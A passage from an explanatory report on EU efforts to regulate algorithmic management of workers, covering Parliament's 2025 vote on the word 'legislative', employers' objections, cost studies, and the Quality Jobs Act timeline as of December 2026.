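Labour inspectorates would check how these systems affect workers' physical and mental health. Parliament wants them to have enough money, training and technical expertise, and to get information about the software on request. Their checks could fill a gap left by the data protection cases, none of which led to a lower target. But the recommendations set no fines and no minimum number of inspectors, so enforcement would depend largely on national budgets. Workers would also have access to evidence in legal proceedings, which could help someone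 in the Uber drivers' position.

### California's new laws

California has already adopted rules similar to two of these ideas. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that bans employers from using AI to discipline or dismiss workers without human oversight and corroborating data, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which co-sponsored it. Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025. Requiring corroborating data goes beyond Parliament's recommendation, because a manager could not dismiss someone based on an AI score alone, even after reviewing it. A second law bans AI surveillance that infers or predicts workers' emotional states or collects their neural data. The EU's ban is limited to biometric data, but the federation does not mention such a limit in California's law. Other laws signed that day ban AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms and give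 workers more information about layoffs caused by AI. As the federation describes them, the laws apply to AI rather than all software and include no general duty to consult unions, so they cover less than either the ETUC or Parliament wants.

### Did Parliament ask for a law?

Published accounts disagree on whether the December vote called for legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex, in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, that MEPs had removed a call for a legislative initiative. The ETUC welcomed the vote as a signal to act, and a month later described it as a call for a "legislative act". Pape, writing for Parliament's research service, says Parliament "called for a directive".

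Buła's draft asked for a directive. The version the employment committee adopted on 11 November 2025, by 41 votes to 6 with 4 abstentions, asked for a "legislative proposal". Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee maintains its call for directive on AI* again described this as a request for a directive, while the European Parliament's *MEPs call for new rules on the use of algorithmic management* called it a request for a law. Bitkom's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), in which the German digital industry association urged MEPs to reject the report, says the committee already wanted an impact assessment and a "Competitiveness and SME Test" first, to examine the effects on companies, including small and medium-sized ones. MEPs therefore did not add these tests later to weaken the request.

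The full Parliament changed only one word. The European People's Party (EPP), the largest group and Buła's own, asked for separate votes on "legislative", which appeared once in the request and once in the annex. MEPs rejected the word both times, according to the European Parliament's *Results of votes* (2025).

| Text | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a proposal, without the word "legislative" | 525 | 55 | 72 |
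| The word "legislative" in the request | 279 | 368 | 6 |
| The word "legislative" in the annex | 278 | 374 | 6 |
| The words "any legislation and" in another paragraph | 486 | 159 | 12 |
| The whole resolution | 451 | 45 | 153 |

Buła voted against the word too, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2025). Only seven EPP members voted to keep it in the request. The Socialists, the Greens and almost all of the Left supported it, while the liberal Renew group split 41 to 25 in favour. Agence Europe at first missed the change and printed a correction, *European Parliament called on European Commission for a ‘proposal’*, in its next issue.

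The EPP had leverage because the resolution needed a majority of all MEPs, about 360 votes, not just a majority of those present. The vote-tracking site HowTheyVote shows that 160 EPP members supported the final text. If they had all abstained, it would have received 291 votes and failed. Deleting the word may have been necessary to win their support, although the voting record cannot show how they would have voted if it had stayed.

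Bertuzzi is therefore right about the deletion, and MEPs do not explicitly ask for a directive or a legislative act in the adopted text. But the text still suggests a law. MEPs ask for a proposal based partly on Article 153(2)(b) of the EU treaty, which lets the EU set minimum standards for working conditions through directives. Several of their recommendations, such as new bans on using workers' data, would also need binding rules, because guidance cannot prohibit anything. MEPs also voted by 486 to 159 to keep a paragraph about how the Commission should design "any legislation" on the subject.

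Pape's description is a reasonable reading of the legal basis, but it is stronger than the text MEPs adopted. The ETUC can fairly say that a large majority wants EU action, but not that it voted to call for a law. Even with the word "legislative", the request would not have forced the Commission to propose a law. Without that word, the Commission can more easily argue that guidance or a non-binding recommendation is enough.

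## What are the objections to a new law?

Employers' organisations argue that existing law already covers software that manages workers, and that another law would duplicate it and burden small companies. They also argue that regulation would slow useful AI, and that national law and collective bargaining should settle the details. They have a good case on overlapping duties and weak enforcement, and both are reasons to draft a new law carefully. But existing law does little about the pace of work, and many workplaces have no union to bargain over it. Evidence on costs is thin, and neither Parliament's study nor the main employers' reply to the Commission estimates the cost of a new directive in euros.

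BusinessEurope submitted its reply to the first consultation on the Quality Jobs Act on 27 January (BusinessEurope, 2026). Employers had made a similar case a year earlier in the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body. In EESC's *Pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2025), 22 members proposed their own text to replace an opinion that the workers' group had initiated. Their counter-opinion uses phrases such as "the EESC considers", but it states the views of its supporters, not the committee's.

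### Existing law and the wait for the AI Act

BusinessEurope lists ten EU laws that already apply to AI at work, including the GDPR, the AI Act, the safety framework directive, and laws on working time and equal treatment. It wants authorities to enforce these laws and proposes a tool that would gather all the requirements in one place. SGI Europe represents employers that provide public services such as water and transport. In its *First-phase consultation of social partners under Article 154 TFEU* (2026), it also prefers coherent use of existing rules to new ones.

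The timing strengthens this argument. The AI Act's duties for employers start in December 2027, and the deadline for national laws on platform work has only just passed, so nobody can yet know which problems will remain once both laws apply in full. According to the counter-opinion, changing the rules before companies have implemented them would send "a very negative message" about investing in AI in Europe.

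Some supporters of stronger rights partly agree. Brando Benifei, a Socialist MEP, told a conference that better enforcement would help workers significantly even before any new legislation, according to FES's *The Future of Quality Jobs and workplace AI* (2025).

The labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano reply that the GDPR, the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive each protect some workers, but none covers every tool used in ordinary employment. They write that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets, unfair schedules or excessive pressure. According to Inside Privacy, a Commission study from March 2025 concluded that existing law addresses only some of the risks to workers. In *Regulating AI at Work*, Adams-Prassl (2026) proposes eight policy options to fill such gaps, including bans on some forms of monitoring and an explicit test of whether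 the use of workers' data is proportionate.

This reply largely succeeds. If a simple formula sets warehouse workers' targets, waiting for the AI Act will not help them, because the act will still not cover the formula in 2027. Better enforcement of the GDPR would not lower the targets either.

A new directive would also take time. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, five years before the deadline for national laws. If a directive on algorithmic management took as long, a proposal at the end of 2026 would not bind employers until the end of 2031. Parliament and governments could study the AI Act's first effects while they negotiated.

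The protections that employers cite have also become weaker. The counter-opinion lists the AI Act's requirement for staff to understand the AI they use, which the Digital Omnibus has since softened. The omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk AI by 16 months. BusinessEurope supports this simplification and warns that new requirements could undo its benefits. Supporting later and lighter duties makes it harder to argue that the AI Act removes the need for another law.

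Employers have a stronger objection on the pace of work, because safety law already requires them to protect health in every aspect of a job. BusinessEurope would also accept a clarification that compulsory risk assessments cover psychosocial and ergonomic risks, as part of a merger of the directives on workplaces and screens. That would make it harder for an employer that had never examined its targets to claim that its assessment was complete. But BusinessEurope wants guidelines rather than binding limits for any remaining mental health problems, and the ETUC has already rejected a few additions to the old directives as too little.

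BusinessEurope also complains that EU social policy often treats individual abuses as common practice and then penalises companies that obey the law. This complaint is fair when applied to Romani's two examples, since no survey shows how many employers misuse such software.

### Overlapping duties and small companies

The counter-opinion counts 116 pieces of legislation in the EU's digital agenda and notes that the EU has promised to cut reporting and other regulatory requirements by 25%. The figure of 116 overstates the problem, because much of that agenda has little to do with managing staff. The counter-opinion names six laws that protect workers when an employer introduces AI.

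Even six laws can overlap. A call centre that wants to score its agents' calls may have to assess the same software twice, once for its effects on their privacy and once for its effects on their health. The German employers' confederation BDA calls for cross-references between the laws and a "once-only" principle in its *Position paper on AI and algorithmic management at work* (2026).

Suppose each assessment takes 30 hours, 20 to describe the software and 10 to examine one type of risk. The two existing assessments take 60 hours, and a third would bring the total to 90. If the company could describe the software once for all three assessments, it would need only 50 hours, less than before the new law. Whether a law adds to the burden depends partly on whether it lets employers combine assessments.

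Small companies would still spend more time per employee. Those 50 hours come to three minutes per employee in a company with 1,000 staff, but five hours in a company with ten. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wants the EU to design rules with the smallest companies in mind from the start. It says the EU has 26.13 million small and medium-sized enterprises, which provide 65% of employment, according to EUbusiness. Exempting them all would therefore be a mistake, since it would exclude most workers. Lighter duties for low-risk software would avoid that.

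BusinessEurope says a different duty, recording daily working hours, costs Danish employers about €389 million a year, or roughly €130 for each of the country's three million or so employees. Even a simple duty can cost a lot in total when it applies to everyone, but a law on algorithmic management would apply only to companies that use it.

Employers also object to copying the Platform Work Directive, which BusinessEurope calls "over-prescriptive" and says was made for a very specific type of company. A delivery app may leave almost every management decision to software, while a hotel may use a program only to plan shifts. Giving both the same duties would make little sense. But exempting all simple software would also exempt the warehouse formula, so the duties would have to depend on what a program does to people as well as how complicated it is.

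### What Parliament's study says about costs and benefits

De Micheli and colleagues compared three ways for the EU to act:

1. a recommendation, which governments and employers could ignore
2. amendments to existing directives, including those on safety, consultation, working time and platform work
3. a new directive on algorithmic management

Parliament's research service commissioned the study to help the employment committee prepare its request to the Commission. Its cover carries the label "Cost of non-Europe", which is used for studies of what the EU loses by not acting. The study still deserves attention because it describes its assumptions and acknowledges that any solution would cost companies money.

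It starts by estimating what would happen without further EU legislation. For each industry, the researchers averaged the shares of workers under algorithmic management in the three countries where they were highest, and assumed that every country would move halfway towards that average. For example, if the top three averaged 75% in transport and another country was at 45%, that country would rise to 60%. This would raise the EU-wide share from 42.3% to 55.5%, which the researchers expect within about five years.

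They then used survey data to estimate the effect on workers. The last column assumes that countries catch up completely.

| Share of workers who report | Now | Halfway | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 23.9% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| That work is bad for their health | 26.9% | 27.5% | 28.2% |
| Autonomy at work | 49.6% | 49.3% | 49.1% |
| A good work-life balance | 84.1% | 83.8% | 83.5% |
| Being able to take an hour off | 67.7% | 66.9% | 66.0% |

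Among about 200 million workers, an increase of 0.8 percentage points means 1.6 million more people under stress. About 26 million more people would be working under such software, so it would add stress for roughly six in every 100 of them. Employers could reasonably call that a small effect, but the figure is an average over harmless and harmful tools, and it leaves out harm to the 42.3% who already work under such software. The estimate is also valid only if the link found in a survey is cause and effect.

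The researchers did not estimate how much of this harm a law would prevent. They rated each option in words, compared with doing nothing:

| | Recommendation | Amending existing laws | New directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal gaps covered | Few | Most or all | Most or all |
| Benefit to workers | Small | Upper medium | Upper medium |
| Cost to companies | Small | Upper medium | Medium |
| Cost to small companies | Small | Upper medium to large | Medium |
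| Cost to public authorities | Small | Upper medium to large | Medium |
| Slower spread of the software | Small | Small, but more than for a directive | Small |

A new directive does better than amendments mainly because it would affect fewer companies. If the EU reopened the Working Time Directive, even a bakery with no management software would have to check whether its duties had changed. This is a good answer to employers who assume that adapting old laws is always simpler. According to the study, companies that operate in several countries would also save money under common rules, since some governments are likely to legislate on their own if the EU does not.

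The study's ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements. It gives a new directive the same "medium" cost rating for small companies as for companies in general, although its text says small companies would carry a heavier relative burden. The study is more useful for choosing between types of law than for deciding whether a law is worth the money.

Members of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) voted to remove the word "legislative" from Parliament's request. Andrzej Buła, the EPP rapporteur, said Europe could support innovative companies "without sacrificing high standards and employee protection", as quoted in ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems*. The group therefore seems to have more doubts about a binding law than about the aim of protecting workers. But without that word, the request could be met with only a recommendation.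 This would probably achieve little, according to the study, especially in small companies that lack the staff or awareness to follow voluntary advice.

### Would regulation slow useful AI?

If software plans a hospital's shifts well, nurses may get fewer late changes and patients may have shorter waits. Delaying such a tool for a year would delay those benefits. BusinessEurope argues that new legal requirements can only delay AI in Europe, widen the productivity gap with other regions and eventually weaken the economy that pays for the EU's social model. Bitkom, which represents the German digital industry, also asks the EU in *Quality Jobs Act* (2026) to put simpler rules and competitiveness first.

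According to the counter-opinion, output per hour worked rose by 0.9% in the euro area between the pandemic and mid-2024, compared with 6.7% in the United States. But that period ended before the AI Act came into force, so the act cannot have caused the difference. The European Central Bank analysis that the counter-opinion cites associates the gap with greater movement of workers between jobs and higher investment in digital technology in the United States. BusinessEurope adds that the EU enacted about 13,000 laws between 2019 and mid-2024, while the United States enacted about 3,000. Those totals cover every subject and don't show what one law on workplace software would do.

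Employers also cite the benefits that workers report. In an OECD survey, about 80% of AI users in finance and manufacturing said AI had improved their performance, and 8% said AI had worsened it. In a Eurobarometer survey, 62% of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively. Both results concern AI in general, and a bank clerk who likes a program that drafts letters may still object to one that scores phone calls.

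De Micheli and colleagues did not measure productivity, so they do not settle the matter. They assumed that productivity depends on how much companies use the software. They expected a directive to slow the software's spread only slightly, so the loss of productivity was bound to look small. They acknowledge that badly designed rules could discourage companies from experimenting and learning to use the tools well. Some small employers would probably postpone adopting complex systems.

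A law could slow some uses of workplace AI without much affecting others. For example, a warehouse may raise its output by using software to find shorter routes between the shelves or to make people pick 22% faster. A rule against dangerous targets would restrict only the second use. BusinessEurope warns that new rules would disrupt companies where algorithmic management is already "firmly embedded", but if it is that common, its effects on workers also matter more.

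The objection is strongest where a proposed ban is too broad. The counter-opinion mentions devices that use biometric data to detect dangerous fatigue, and Parliament's proposed ban on biometric data has no exception for safety. The ban could therefore deprive workers of a tool that prevents accidents. The EESC's own later opinion, *Enhancing quality in employment and working conditions*, also predicts that AI will improve safety and productivity, provided that employers respect the human-in-control principle.

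### Should national law and bargaining decide?

BusinessEurope argues that the people who work in a warehouse can judge better than the EU what pace is safe there, so it prefers agreements for a particular company or sector. It also argues that good support or more freedom can make up for heavy demands in a job, so no law can prescribe what a good job looks like. In BDA's *Stellungnahme zum geplanten Gesetzespaket der Europäischen Kommission zum „Quality Jobs Act“* (2026), German employers say that agreements between employers and unions must always take precedence over new EU rules.

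Pape notes that countries differ in their approaches to labour inspections, workers' representation and collective bargaining, and that these differences caused friction over the EU directive on minimum wages.

But an EU directive can set minimum standards and leave the rest to national law and agreements. For example, it could require employers to show that a target is safe and let each warehouse set the number. The BDA's demand would be a problem if it meant agreements could go below the minimum. The GDPR does not allow agreements to lower its protection of employees' data, and a new directive could do the same.

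Bargaining has also reached few workplaces so far. Euronews reported in October 2025 that UNI Europa, a federation of service workers' unions, had counted 23 agreements in Europe that mention algorithmic management. One agreement may cover a whole industry, so the number of workers involved could be large, but an agreement can mention the subject without protecting workers much. The article also says that unions can't afford to hire experts on algorithms, who could help them negotiate better agreements.

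Employers point out that social dialogue has already produced results at EU level. In 2020 BusinessEurope, SMEunited, the ETUC and others signed a framework agreement on digitalisation, which covers surveillance and says that humans should stay in control of AI. Such agreements rely on the signatories' national members to put them into practice, so a worker cannot sue an employer just for ignoring one.

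BusinessEurope says it is ready to explore talks on algorithmic management, but it opposes any obligation to negotiate. That weakens its case for leaving the matter to bargaining, because workers would have only existing laws to rely on if their employer refused to talk or if nobody represented them.

### What did the OECD experiment find?

*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, OECD, 2025) reports an experiment on whether employers and workers can both gain from consultation. Workers in three German manufacturing companies took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system. The researchers could change the system's settings to affect both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how the system should operate.

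Suppose such a group had to decide how a program assigns tasks. If the program gives workers one task at a time, they finish 100 tasks a shift but cannot control the order. If it shows three tasks and lets them choose, they finish 98 and can save heavy work until after a break. Managers might accept the small loss if workers finished only 90 without the program.

The groups agreed on a design that they believed kept the productivity gains and improved the quality of the work. Aloisi and De Stefano cite this as evidence that consultation preserves productivity and improves jobs. This slightly overstates the result, which was mainly the participants' own judgement of the design, not months of output and health records from a real factory.

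An experiment at three companies can refute the claim that consultation must always reduce productivity by showing that such an agreement is possible, but it can't establish how often one would happen. A company that agrees to take part in an experiment may have better relations with its staff than most, and a simulation puts nobody's wages or job at risk. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more people and in other industries and countries.

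The choice of Germany also matters, because works councils there can delay monitoring software, which gives managers a reason to listen to workers. The discussion might go differently in a country where employers can hear workers' views and then ignore them.

### Is consultation too weak?

Some critics think Parliament's proposals do too little. Aloisi and De Stefano write that workers gain no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before the employer installs it. They want collective bargaining to cover whether a company introduces a system and how that system works. They would also require employers to suspend harmful systems and to remain responsible for software they buy from suppliers.

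Consultation leaves the decision to the employer, while bargaining aims at an agreement that binds both sides. In a call centre, for example, consultation might lead management to explain the scoring formula better, but a bargained agreement could stop the scores from affecting bonuses.

The experience of British call centres supports the critics, because employers there often consulted staff only after choosing the software. German experience suggests that companies can still use AI productively when workers have stronger rights. In heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*, Martin Krzywdzinski, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, says that consulting a works council can slow the introduction of a system but that the time is well spent.

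BusinessEurope replies that collective agreements work only if both sides enter them freely. That is a reasonable objection to forcing companies to sign, but a duty to negotiate in good faith would not force them to. De Micheli and colleagues suggest a compromise in which member states could give works councils or sectoral agreements a share in decisions about very high-risk tools, while consultation would be enough for the rest.

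A right to bargain would still need a rule for what happens when talks fail. In Germany, a conciliation board decides. If the law instead let the employer go ahead, workers who could not strike would have little more power than if they were only consulted.

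## How far has the demand got towards becoming law?

As of 7 December 2026, the ETUC's demand had not led to a legislative proposal. The European Commission was due to publish its Quality Jobs Act, which is expected to include rules on algorithmic management, on 15 December. The Commission has finished the two consultations that the EU treaty requires. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text, and each country then has to write it into national law. If that takes as long as it did for other recent labour directives, employers will not have to comply until 2031.

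| Stage | Dates | Position on 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First consultation of the social partners | 4 December 2025 to 29 January 2026 | Finished |
| Second consultation | 20 July to 28 September 2026 | Finished |
| Commission proposal | Due on 15 December 2026 | Not published |
| Negotiations in Parliament and the Council | From 2027 | Not started |
| National laws | Usually two to three years after adoption | Not started |

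When the 27 commissioners adopt the Quality Jobs Act, they will only be approving a proposal. It becomes EU law when Parliament and the Council adopt it as well.

### The plan before Romani's speech

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen first promised a Quality Jobs Roadmap, a strategy with no legal force. About 200 organisations took part in preparing it, according to the European Commission's *Quality jobs for companies and workers in Europe*. In September 2025, before the roadmap was finished, von der Leyen announced that a law would follow. Slides by the ETUC (2025) also describe the roadmap as non-binding, and the law as one or more legislative initiatives.

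On 4 December 2025, the Commission published the roadmap and opened the first consultation on the act. Algorithmic management was one of the subjects, so the issue was on the Commission's agenda four months before Romani spoke.

The speech could still have influenced what the Commission planned to propose, but there is no evidence that it did. Pape's July 2026 paper explains the origins of the act, starting with Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, and does not mention the April meeting. The second consultation began three months after the speech and again covered algorithmic management, but it would probably have done so anyway.

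### What the consultations are for

Article 154 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the Commission to consult the social partners twice, first on whether and in what direction the EU should act, and then on what the proposal should contain. In the first round, 12 trade union organisations and 22 employers' organisations replied, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). The Commission does not have to follow the majority of replies.

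The social partners can also negotiate an agreement themselves. They have nine months, which they can extend with the Commission's consent. If they reach one, they can ask for it to become a directive. The Commission may then propose it to the Council, which accepts or rejects it, while Parliament is only informed. The EU's rules on part-time and fixed-term work were made this way in the 1990s.

A more recent example is less encouraging. In January 2021, Parliament asked for a directive on the right to disconnect, meaning the right to ignore work messages outside working hours. Nearly six years later, there is still no proposal. The ETUC and the main employers' organisations began talks on it in 2022, but the talks collapsed in November 2023. The Commission then held two consultations, which ended in October 2025. Their results will feed into the Quality Jobs Act, according to *The EU Quality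 Jobs Act*, a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper.

BusinessEurope said in January that it was willing to explore talks on algorithmic management. If formal talks had begun when the second consultation closed, they could have lasted until the end of June 2027, and the Commission would normally have waited for them to finish. Its plan to publish in December suggests that unions and employers did not start such talks. Employers also have little reason to make concessions before they know how strict the law will be.

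### What the Commission has said about algorithmic management

In the second consultation, the Commission said it aimed to make automated decisions "more transparent and human-centred" and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. The table compares the Commission's published plans, including those Pape describes, with Romani's requests and the ETUC's call for an AI at work act.

| Request | What the Commission is considering |
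|---|---|
| Binding duties for employers | Legislation, possibly combined with non-binding measures |
| A right to challenge and overturn automated decisions | More transparent and human-centred decisions |
| Mandatory assessment of psychosocial risks | Action on psychosocial hazards as part of updated safety rules |
| Stronger rights to information and consultation | Earlier involvement of workers in company decisions during the green and digital transitions |

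The subjects match more closely than the commitments. Suppose a call centre tells an agent that a program rated a call 62 out of 100 and that a supervisor confirmed the score. The decision is more transparent and a human took part in it, but the agent may still be unable to get the score changed. "Human-centred" could mean a right to a proper review, or something much weaker.

The Commission's stated aim also mentions excessive monitoring but not excessive targets. A rule on monitoring might stop a warehouse from recording every short pause but still let it raise the hourly target every week. Rules on psychosocial hazards could cover the target if they are specific enough. The consultation puts these hazards under safety and health, together with extreme heat, rather than under AI. This partly meets the ETUC's wish not to treat stress as a side issue of digitalisation, but the ETUC wants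 a separate directive on stress.

Enforcement is another of the five areas in the consultation, and the Commission mentions stronger labour inspections and sanctions for employers that break the rules. These measures could go further than Parliament's recommendations on algorithmic management, which set no fines.

Pape writes that EU action would also support the use of AI at work, and that the Commission could try to reduce administrative burdens and clarify how the existing laws fit together. Employers asked for much of this. A proposal could therefore give workers new rights and still disappoint the ETUC, for example by exempting simple software or letting one general assessment satisfy several laws.

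### One law or several?

When the first consultation began, Agence Europe's *AI at work, health, subcontracting* reported that the act might be a single law or a package of initiatives, some of them non-legislative. DLA Piper's briefing, written during the second consultation, says the Commission had still not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several instruments. The treaty article on working conditions allows the EU to set minimum standards only through directives, so the name "act" does not settle the question.

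Whether the Commission proposes one directive or several could affect how quickly any rules on algorithmic management arrive. The consultation also covered subcontracting, which is common in construction and transport and on which unions and employers disagree sharply. If one directive covered both subjects, a dispute about subcontracting could delay the rules on algorithmic management for years. Separate directives would avoid that, but they would make it easier for governments to pass only the parts they like. The Commission could also propose a directive on subcontracting and only a recommendation on algorithmic management.

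money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii* (2026), a Romanian news report from August, called AI and algorithms in personnel management one of the most important chapters of the planned law. Some unions have other priorities. On 1 December, 800 workers from farming and food, hospitality, transport and construction rallied outside the Commission's headquarters, according to EFBWW, the European federation of building workers' unions. Their demands included limits on subcontracting, rules for labour agencies and more inspections, but nothing on algorithmic management. The three federations that organised the rally said they would judge the act by whether it contained binding rules on subcontracting and agencies.

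### The position in December 2026

Aloisi and De Stefano wrote on 30 November that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president for jobs and social rights, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December with a chapter on algorithmic management. A week later, the date for adoption was 15 December, according to Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026), a Slovak news report. That is slightly later than Mînzatu had hoped but still within the Commission's original schedule of the last quarter of 2026.

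According to the headline of the Slovak report, unions are asking the Commission to rework the act, so they may have seen a draft or heard what it contains. But the Commission had not published any provisions by 7 December, and it can change a draft until the commissioners approve it. It is therefore too early to say how the proposal will deal with monitoring, human review or psychosocial risks.

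The Commission normally publishes an impact assessment with a proposal of this kind. The assessment compares several options, including doing nothing, and estimates what each would cost and achieve. Before publication, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a Commission body independent of the departments that draft laws, checks the assessment's quality. If the board's opinion is negative, the department usually has to revise the assessment and resubmit it. The assessment could provide an estimate in euros of what a law on algorithmic management would cost employers, which has been missing from the debate.

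### Pressures within the Commission

Mînzatu cannot issue the proposal alone. The commissioners decide together, usually by consensus, and the main task of some is to reduce regulation. Individual commissioners' views on the rules on algorithmic management are not publicly known, but Finunions' *Komission työohjelma painottaa edelleen kilpailukykyä ja sääntelyn purkamista* (2026), published in November, says the Commission's new work programme still emphasises competitiveness and deregulation and contains few important binding proposals for employees.

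Susanna Salovaara, who heads Finunions, fears that the political climate will water down EU rules on AI at work, according to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026). As a union representative, Salovaara has a reason to raise the alarm before the Commission decides. Still, the Commission has already proposed a law that postponed and softened parts of the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, which Parliament and the Council adopted in 2026. If it now proposed new rules on AI at work, the Commission would have to explain why employers need relief from one set of duties but also a new set covering some of the same software.

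The Commission is also under pressure to go ahead with the act. Von der Leyen has promised it publicly, and in October the ETUC reminded the Commission of this commitment, according to Teraz.sk's *ETUC* (2026). Dropping the act would be embarrassing, so the unions are more likely to be disappointed by a weak text than by no text at all. In March, the EU's Economic and Social Committee adopted an opinion on how AI could strengthen workers' rights and improve jobs, according to EESC (2026), but its opinions do not bind the Commission.

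### What the governments could block

Governments take formal positions only when they have a proposal to discuss, but Pape expects their different approaches to employment to resurface then. Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of December, has promised to lead a discussion on high-quality jobs. If the proposal appears on 15 December, most of the early work will fall to Lithuania, which takes over in January 2027.

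Most rules on working conditions, safety and consultation need a qualified majority in the Council, which means at least 15 of the 27 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany and France together have about a third of the population, so they could block a law with the support of only a few smaller countries.

That happened with the Platform Work Directive. In February 2024, Germany, France, Greece and Estonia withheld their support, and the directive fell short of a majority. It passed the following month after Greece and Estonia changed their minds. The main dispute was about when a platform worker counts as an employee. The rules on automated monitoring and decisions were much less disputed, which is encouraging for the ETUC. But those rules affected a limited number of platforms, while rules for all employers would also cover hospitals, banks and the governments'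 own offices.

Some of the ETUC's ideas would be harder to pass because the treaty requires all 27 governments to agree to EU rules on the collective representation of workers. This expressly includes co-determination, the right that lets German works councils delay monitoring software, so a single government could block a similar right for the whole EU. Rules on informing and consulting workers need only a qualified majority, which gives Parliament's more modest request a much better chance.

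The treaty article also excludes pay. Denmark, supported by Sweden, asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the minimum wage directive, partly on these grounds. Both countries leave wages to unions and employers. In November 2025, the court upheld most of the directive but struck out two provisions that interfered directly with pay. A rule requiring a person rather than a program to decide on pay cuts would probably be legally safer, because it concerns who decides rather than how much anyone earns. A duty to share the profits from AI through higher wages, which the ETUC has also suggested, would be much riskier.

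National parliaments also have eight weeks to object that a proposal deals with something member states could handle better themselves. If a third of them object, the Commission must reconsider the proposal, but it can still keep it. Two of the first three proposals to reach that threshold concerned labour law. The Commission withdrew the first, a 2012 proposal on the right to strike, but went ahead with the other, a 2016 proposal on workers posted to other countries.

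### Parliament's report on psychosocial risks

Parliament's employment committee will probably lead work on the act. It is also responsible for Estelle Ceulemans's report on stress and mental health at work, which calls for a directive on psychosocial risks. The report was still in preparation in July 2026, according to Pape.

The report, like Parliament's resolution of December 2025, could not force the Commission to propose anything. The largest group could also ask MEPs again to remove the word "legislative".

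The report could be more useful as a source of amendments. If the act contains only a general duty to consider stress, for example, MEPs could try to add Ceulemans's requirement for an assessment before a company starts scoring calls or timing scans. Parliament has far more power over a proposal than it has when requesting one, because the directive cannot pass without its consent.

### How long could it take?

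Three recent labour directives give an idea of how long a law might take after the Commission proposes it. The directive on working conditions gives workers the right to written information about their jobs and to more predictable hours.

| Directive | Proposed | Adopted | Deadline for national laws | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working conditions | December 2017 | June 2019 | August 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
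| Minimum wages | October 2020 | October 2022 | November 2024 | About 4 years |
| Platform work | December 2021 | October 2024 | December 2026 | About 5 years |

If the Commission publishes its proposal on 15 December and the remaining steps take four to five years, national laws will be due between the end of 2030 and the end of 2031. The proposal for the Quality Jobs Act would then come just over a year after the first consultation began, compared with eight to ten months for each of these three directives.

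The EU would adopt the act in mid-2028 if it moved as fast as the working conditions directive. If it took as long as the Platform Work Directive, adoption would slip to October 2029, after the European elections in June, and a newly elected Parliament with different priorities might have to finish the work.

The final deadline does not guarantee that workers can use their new rights. On 2 December 2026, the deadline for the Platform Work Directive, the Commission urged countries to apply it "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Poland's deputy labour minister, Sebastian Gajewski, had already said in Money.pl's *Rząd nie dotrzyma terminu. Ustawa utknęła w resorcie pracy. Znowu [WYWIAD]* (2026) that his country would be late and that the bill would go to parliament early in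 2027. The Commission can take a late country to the Court of Justice and ask for fines, but that can take years, and the money goes to the EU budget rather than to the couriers waiting for the law.
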